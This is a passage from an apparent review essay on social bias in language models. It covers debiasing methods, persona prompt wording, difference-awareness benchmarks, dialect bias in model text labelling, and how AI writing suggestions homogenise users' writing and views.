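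Prama and colleagues tried to remove the gap between "we" and "they" directly, with a method they call ION (Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization). They collected 3,000 sentences that GPT-4.1 had rated as biased. GPT-4.1 then wrote a moral judgement of each sentence and a more balanced version of that judgement. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the balanced judgements, and also trained them to prefer these to the original ones. GPT-4.1 scored the models' own sentences before and after, on the 100-point scale from the earlier test:

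| Model | "We are", before | "We are", after | "They are", before | "They are", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 64.1 | 22.6 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 64.5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |

Putting a few examples in the prompt instead of retraining had much less effect. Three examples lowered Llama's scores only to 49.9 and 59.9.

The abstract reports that ION reduced "sentiment divergence" by up to 69%. That figure matches the drop in the scores GPT-4.1 gave to "we" sentences from GPT-2 and Gemma-2, but the largest drop in the table is 76%. On the separate check with a dictionary of happy and sad words, the gap between "we" and "they" fell by almost 90%, from 0.47 to 0.05. But 0.47 is also the gap reported for the five larger models tested earlier in the paper, so 0.47 and 0.05 may not describe the same models.

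GPT-4.1 chose the training sentences, wrote the balanced judgements and marked the results, so a model that had merely picked up GPT-4.1's idea of a neutral tone would score well. The vocabulary gives some evidence that this happened. After training, the words typical of "we" sentences included "excited", "pleased", "services" and "family-owned", which suggests that the models had replaced partisan language with the language of press releases. Human readers could judge whether the bias had gone if they weren't told which version wrote each sentence.

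### Changing only the prompt

Researchers can also keep the model the same and reword the prompt, so any difference in the text must come from the wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* examined 47 earlier papers and found three common ways of giving a persona an identity: a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). To introduce the persona, researchers told the model who it was, asked it to think of such a person, or gave the details as answers in an interview. The study tested all nine combinations on the same groups.

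Surnames and interviews lowered the number of marked words. They also reduced the share of Black personas with words such as "resilience" and of non-white personas with words such as "heritage". Both generally made the descriptions more varied, though not in the two largest Llama and Gemma models.

The effect on language was larger. When the prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English. It wrote none in another language when the prompt used a surname or gave the same label in an interview. But the interview didn't always help. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 8.3% when the prompt simply told the model that it was Hispanic and 12.6% when the prompt used an interview.

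A surname could reduce stereotypes only because the model doesn't connect it with a group. Someone who reads an answer by "Ms. Jackson" may never wonder whether she is Black. In that case, the remedy would hide the identity without changing the model's associations.

The same study also compared the models' survey answers with each group's real opinions. OLMo 2 7B came closest. Its average distance from a group's opinions was 0.14 with surnames in any format, 0.14 with ordinary labels outside an interview, and 0.12 with labels in an interview. Surnames therefore made the portraits less stereotyped without making the opinions more accurate, although first names had brought some free-text answers closer to real ones in the experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. The interview format looks like the better remedy because it improved both portraits and opinions while still naming the group.

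### A reporter who is a stranger everywhere

Wan and colleagues used prompts to test two explanations for why models wrote reporters who sounded at home only in the United States. One was that the models lacked information about other countries. The researchers gave GPT-4o the five most relevant passages they could retrieve from Wikipedia or Reddit, but this didn't reduce the bias. A simple shortage of facts therefore seems an unlikely cause, though the test doesn't rule out unfamiliarity, because five passages can't convey everything a person learns by living in a country such as Zambia.

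The other explanation was that the models weren't applying the standards of a fair interview. Instructions about fairness did reduce the gap, and having a model criticise and rewrite the interview usually reduced it further. These are the percentages of GPT-4o's interviews in which the reporter sounded like an outsider:

| Method | United States | Average of nine other countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
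| Original prompt | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Fairness instructions | 49 | 86 | 37 |
| Model revises its own draft | 72 | 84 | 13 |
| Separate critic and reviser | 66 | 87 | 21 |
| Repeated critique and planning | 80 | 93 | 13 |

The separate critic and reviser cut the gap by an average of 63% across the five models. But GPT-4o's reporter became an outsider more often in every country. Its gap shrank because the percentage for American interviews started much lower and rose more, and two percentages near 100 can't be far apart.

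This outcome was partly built into the method, because the version with repeated critique treated "insider positioning" and assumed background knowledge as faults to correct. Readers in Papua New Guinea gain little if the reporter still treats them as exotic and now treats Americans that way too. Making the reporter equally familiar with both places would produce the same small gap, so a measure of othering needs to record how much the text others each group, as well as the difference between groups.

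### Differences that a model should keep

A model could pass most fairness tests by ignoring groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They argue that this is a mistake, because some differences are real and some should matter. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini, which advised that a synagogue must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants for rabbi alike, although American law doesn't require this.

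The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 16,000 in all. Four sets concern facts about the religions of different countries, the make-up of occupations, American law and claims for asylum. The other four concern values, such as which of two assumptions would do more harm, or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half.

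They scored each model in two ways. Suppose that a model correctly picks out a group in $A$ of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly picks one out in $W$ of the 1,000 where it shouldn't. Then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A hypothetical model with $A = 750$ and $W = 250$ scores 0.75 on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. If an instruction to avoid bias makes it more cautious, so that $A$ falls to 500 and $W$ to 100, its contextual awareness rises to 0.83 but its difference awareness drops to 0.50. The model then makes fewer unjust distinctions but misses half of the justified ones.

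Among the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B did best on popular fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences led models to make distinctions even where none belonged.

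People disagree about the answers to the questions about values, such as those on affirmative action and who may wear what. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose. The factual questions avoid this problem, and debiasing instructions made answers worse on most of those too. *DART* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to recognise relevant differences, similarly criticises most debiasing methods for assuming that less difference is always better.

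Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had each model first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons on the four sets about values, with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna.

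A model that drew distinctions everywhere would also do well on that score alone. Supplying the correct answer to the first step didn't always improve the second, and sometimes made it worse. Zhang and colleagues intervened more directly by switching off the internal units most strongly associated with each rule. Correct answers fell by an average of 17% on questions that called for a distinction and 35% on questions that called for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of random units did much less damage, so the models seem to have some internal basis for both rules.

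Demir and colleagues tried to train a model to use this kind of judgement in open-ended answers. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair according to whether the difference should affect the answer. For pairs where it shouldn't, their training pushed the model towards answers of equal quality.

Comparing the reward model's scores for the two answers directly would be unreliable, because the reward model may score everything lower when the prompt mentions a woman. The most refined of their methods therefore scores both answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt about a woman and $x'$ the same prompt about a man, with answers $y$ and $y'$. If $\tau$ swaps the gendered words in an answer and $r$ is the reward, training reduces

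$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many answers. Suppose the woman's answers average 6 under her prompt and the man's average 7 under his. If the man's answers, reworded for a woman, also average 6 under her prompt, then the answers were equally good and the reward model caused the gap. If they still average 7, the man was getting better answers.

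Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups, kept overall quality and still let models adapt where identity was relevant. This is a better aim than removing every difference. But a reward is a single number, so two answers can get the same reward for different reasons. In *Unequal Voices*, for example, one tenant was told about parking and another about diversity, and a reward model might well have given both replies the same score.

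## Evidence from real conversations, text labelling and readers

Researchers have tested models for bias by asking them to imagine an Asian woman or to finish a sentence that begins "They are". People usually ask chatbots for help with an email, an essay or some code instead, so a bias found in experiments might rarely appear in the replies they get. Even if it does, it might not affect readers.

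### "We" and "they" in real chats

After their completion tests, Hu and colleagues looked for the same gap between "we" and "they" in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with 25 models. The researchers took the sentences that began "We are" or "They are", 20,754 by models and 4,641 by users, and scored them with the same sentiment program.

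When a model was writing, the odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher after "we" than after "they", and the odds of a negative one were 57% higher after "they". For users, the figures were 86% and 158%. In their preprint, Hu and colleagues give the odds ratios for each collection:

| Writer | Positive after "we" | Negative after "they" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Users in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
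| Models in LMSYS | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users in LMSYS | 1.55 | 3.08 |

In both collections, the users' "they" sentences leaned negative more strongly than the models' did, and more strongly than those in ordinary web text, where the odds ratio was 1.70.

These conversations are more realistic than a two-word prompt, but they are harder to interpret because users choose the topics. Someone who asks for a wedding speech will get cheerful sentences beginning "We are", while someone who complains about the neighbours may get a reply that begins "They are being inconsiderate". In both cases, the model is doing what the user wanted. As in the completion tests, "they" may also not refer to people. For example, a user may type "They are not working" about two lines of code.

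Hu and colleagues acknowledge that biased messages from users may have influenced the models' replies. They also didn't adjust for topic in their analysis of these conversations. Researchers could separate the model's contribution from the user's by sending the same messages again with "we" and "they" swapped.

The models wrote roughly one such sentence for every 70 conversations. The result shows that the gap exists outside the laboratory, at least in models from 2023 and 2024, but an ordinary user won't often see it in this form.

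### The same text with a different name

Companies and researchers also use language models to label text, for example to sort job applications or flag abusive posts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tests whether a name or a dialect changes the labels, using over four million judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

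In the first experiment, models read short introductions such as "Hi, I'm Darnell. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." They answered yes or no to 39 questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or worth hiring. The study changed only the name, comparing Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic names with White ones.

Most of the differences were small. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with White names, but the difference was on average about one extra "yes" in 80 texts. Of 2,964 comparisons between a minority's names and White names, 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest average gap favoured people with Arab names, whom models judged worth hiring 7.6 percentage points more often than people with White names.

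In the second experiment, models read the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The gaps were much larger. These are the average differences in "yes" answers across the 19 models, in percentage points:

| Question | Black name instead of White name | Black dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
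| Worth hiring? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to penalise Black names in hiring, because auditors often check for this, but have paid less attention to dialect. That would explain why the first row changes sign. The study didn't include base models, which could have shown whether the later training is responsible.

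The gaps were largest on questions about the text, such as whether its tone is professional, but many people would say that "ain't" doesn't belong in a job application. The gaps on questions about the writer, such as whether they are intelligent or have been to prison, were smaller but harder to excuse, which makes them better evidence of bias against a group. On average, "yes" answers about intelligence fell by 17.9 points when the text was in dialect. Llama 4 Maverick labelled none of the standard versions as written by someone who had been in prison, but it gave 22% of the dialect versions that label. A comparison with a dialect that Americans associate with rural White people would help show how much of this is due to race and how much to non-standard grammar.

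Some of the results on names don't match familiar stereotypes. Models rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined and less compliant than people with White names, and people with Arab names as less angry. The names may also suggest more than race. The list of Black women's names includes Earnestine, Hattie and Mable, which sound like older women's names, so age could explain part of a difference in ratings.

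Labelling is a different task from writing, so a model that guesses badly here might still write a fair story about Darnell. Like the boys in Tajfel's experiments, the models had little to go on except a sign of group membership. Still, the study shows that models act on such signs even when nobody mentions them in the question. This matters for audits of generated text because *Unequal Voices* and *InsideOut* both used a model as the judge. A model that judges the same sentence differently depending on who seems to have written it could create or hide a gap between groups.

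### Writing with a model's suggestions

Many people use language models through autocomplete. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how this affects Indian and American writers. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and a request for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

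The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising the average cosine similarity between them from 0.48 to 0.54 ($d = 0.44$). To see which group had changed more, the researchers compared each group's essays written with suggestions to the other group's essays written without them. The suggestions moved Indian essays towards the Americans' unaided style ($d = 0.22$) more than they moved American essays towards the Indians' ($d = 0.12$). These averages come from thousands of pairs of essays by only 118 people, so they are less certain than the tiny $p$ values imply.

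In another test, which didn't depend on pairs, the researchers trained a program to tell which country an essay came from. For the requests for leave, which hardly mention anything Indian or American, its accuracy was 82.9% without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of what the program could detect. This test used only 53 requests written without suggestions and 65 with them.

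The suggestions also changed the content of the essays. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while another who had suggestions wrote that Diwali was "filled with happiness and warmth". Essays about biryani written with suggestions mentioned "rich flavors" instead of regional recipes. The researchers call this a Western gaze. The essays describe a group from outside, even though the writers belonged to it. The researchers picked out these examples themselves, and it would be useful to know whether Indian readers see the same difference.

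A model's suggestions may have less effect when they agree with what people would have written anyway. In an experiment by Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, 414 people wrote short stories on a phone. Some had no suggestions, while others had single-word suggestions that either followed gender stereotypes or went against them. The table gives the number of male characters for each female one:

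| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Suggestions against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no statistically significant difference. The study could have missed a harmful effect, because only 74 people wrote without suggestions and they created very few female presidents, which left little room for suggestions to lower that number. Suggestions against the stereotype did make a difference for all three characters, but men still outnumbered women. People were also less willing to accept a word that would make the detective a woman ($d = 0.48$).

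Women made up 26.3% of American detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a female detective 52.2% of the time for women to make up the same share of the detectives in people's stories. An audit of the model alone would therefore underestimate the share of male detectives in the finished stories.

Suggestions can also change what the writer thinks. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 1,506 people in which an assistant set up to argue for or against social media shifted the opinions people gave in a later survey. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) studied 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers, who hadn't noticed the influence and felt in full control. Opinions about a group of people may be harder to shift than opinions about social media.

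### What readers notice

The measurements of homogeneity bias did not show whether people would notice that a model's texts are alike. The best evidence that they do concerns people who write with AI, rather than people AI describes. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit. About 10,000 other people rated both versions on 29 attributes of the writer and the text without knowing which was which.

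Ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of how confident the writer seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. With AI, the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high, and the odds that they would think the writer was White were 1.1 times as high. So AI assistance made writers seem more alike and slightly closer to the default person. But the experiment didn't compare groups of writers, and it can't show whether readers would find a model's stories about Black Americans more alike than its stories about White Americans.

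Few experiments have measured what people think of a group after reading a model's text about it. Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) come close in *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*. They randomly assigned 2,141 people to read a model's replies to questions about opioid addiction, replies that people had written on Reddit, or nothing. Everyone rated their attitudes before and after on a 1-to-5 scale.

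Attitudes towards people with an addiction improved by 0.06 points among those who read the model's replies and by 0.02 among those who read nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. They worsened by 0.11 among those who read the Reddit replies, so the model's text did better than the human text it might replace. The model's replies did improve attitudes to medical treatment for addiction. However, these replies were advice to someone in trouble, and readers might react differently to a series of portraits in which every member of a group is resilient.

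Stereotypes can also hurt people without changing anyone's beliefs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, showed 600 people image search results with mistakes, some of which wrongly identified an oven in pictures of women. Compared with other mistakes, the oven mistakes had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about women, their attitudes or how they labelled pictures afterwards. But when the researchers asked another 100 people to rate how harmful such mistakes felt from 0 to 9, women rated the stereotyped ones 1.06 points higher than neutral ones, while men made no clear distinction.

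This was a single exposure to pictures, and years of reading may have a different effect. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), members of stereotyped groups deliberately got chatbots to produce stereotypes. Afterwards, they reported more distress and a lower opinion of their group's standing.

### The experiment that is missing

Markus Brauer and Abdelatif Er-rafiy reported in 2011 that people became less prejudiced against a group, and discriminated against it less, after seeing it portrayed as varied. One possible reason, reported in *Inducing perceived group variability triggers the incorporation of counter-stereotypic information*, is that people who see a group as varied more readily let an untypical member change their view of the whole group.

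If showing a group's variety reduces prejudice, repetitive portrayals might increase or sustain it, but this is only indirect support for the concern about language models. Brauer and Er-rafiy's portrayals made variety obvious, whereas the gaps in variety in models' stories are small, and a reader may see only one or two stories. The evidence that dehumanising descriptions lead people to choose harsher punishments is also indirect, because chatbots rarely write anything so hostile.

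A direct test would randomly assign people to four conditions. The first set of readers would get twenty unedited stories that a model wrote about members of a group. The second would get twenty equally flattering stories about more varied lives, the third would get stories by members of the group, and the fourth would read about something else. Everyone would then do Linville and colleagues' task with 100 imaginary members of the group, and divide some money between a member and an outsider. Researchers would need to repeat the test for a default group, such as White Americans, to learn whether repetitive stories harm some groups more than others.

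The effect of one sitting would probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two conditions, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

readers in each. For a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, that is about 1,570 readers per condition, or 6,300 for the four conditions. Röttger and colleagues recruited more than that for their main study.
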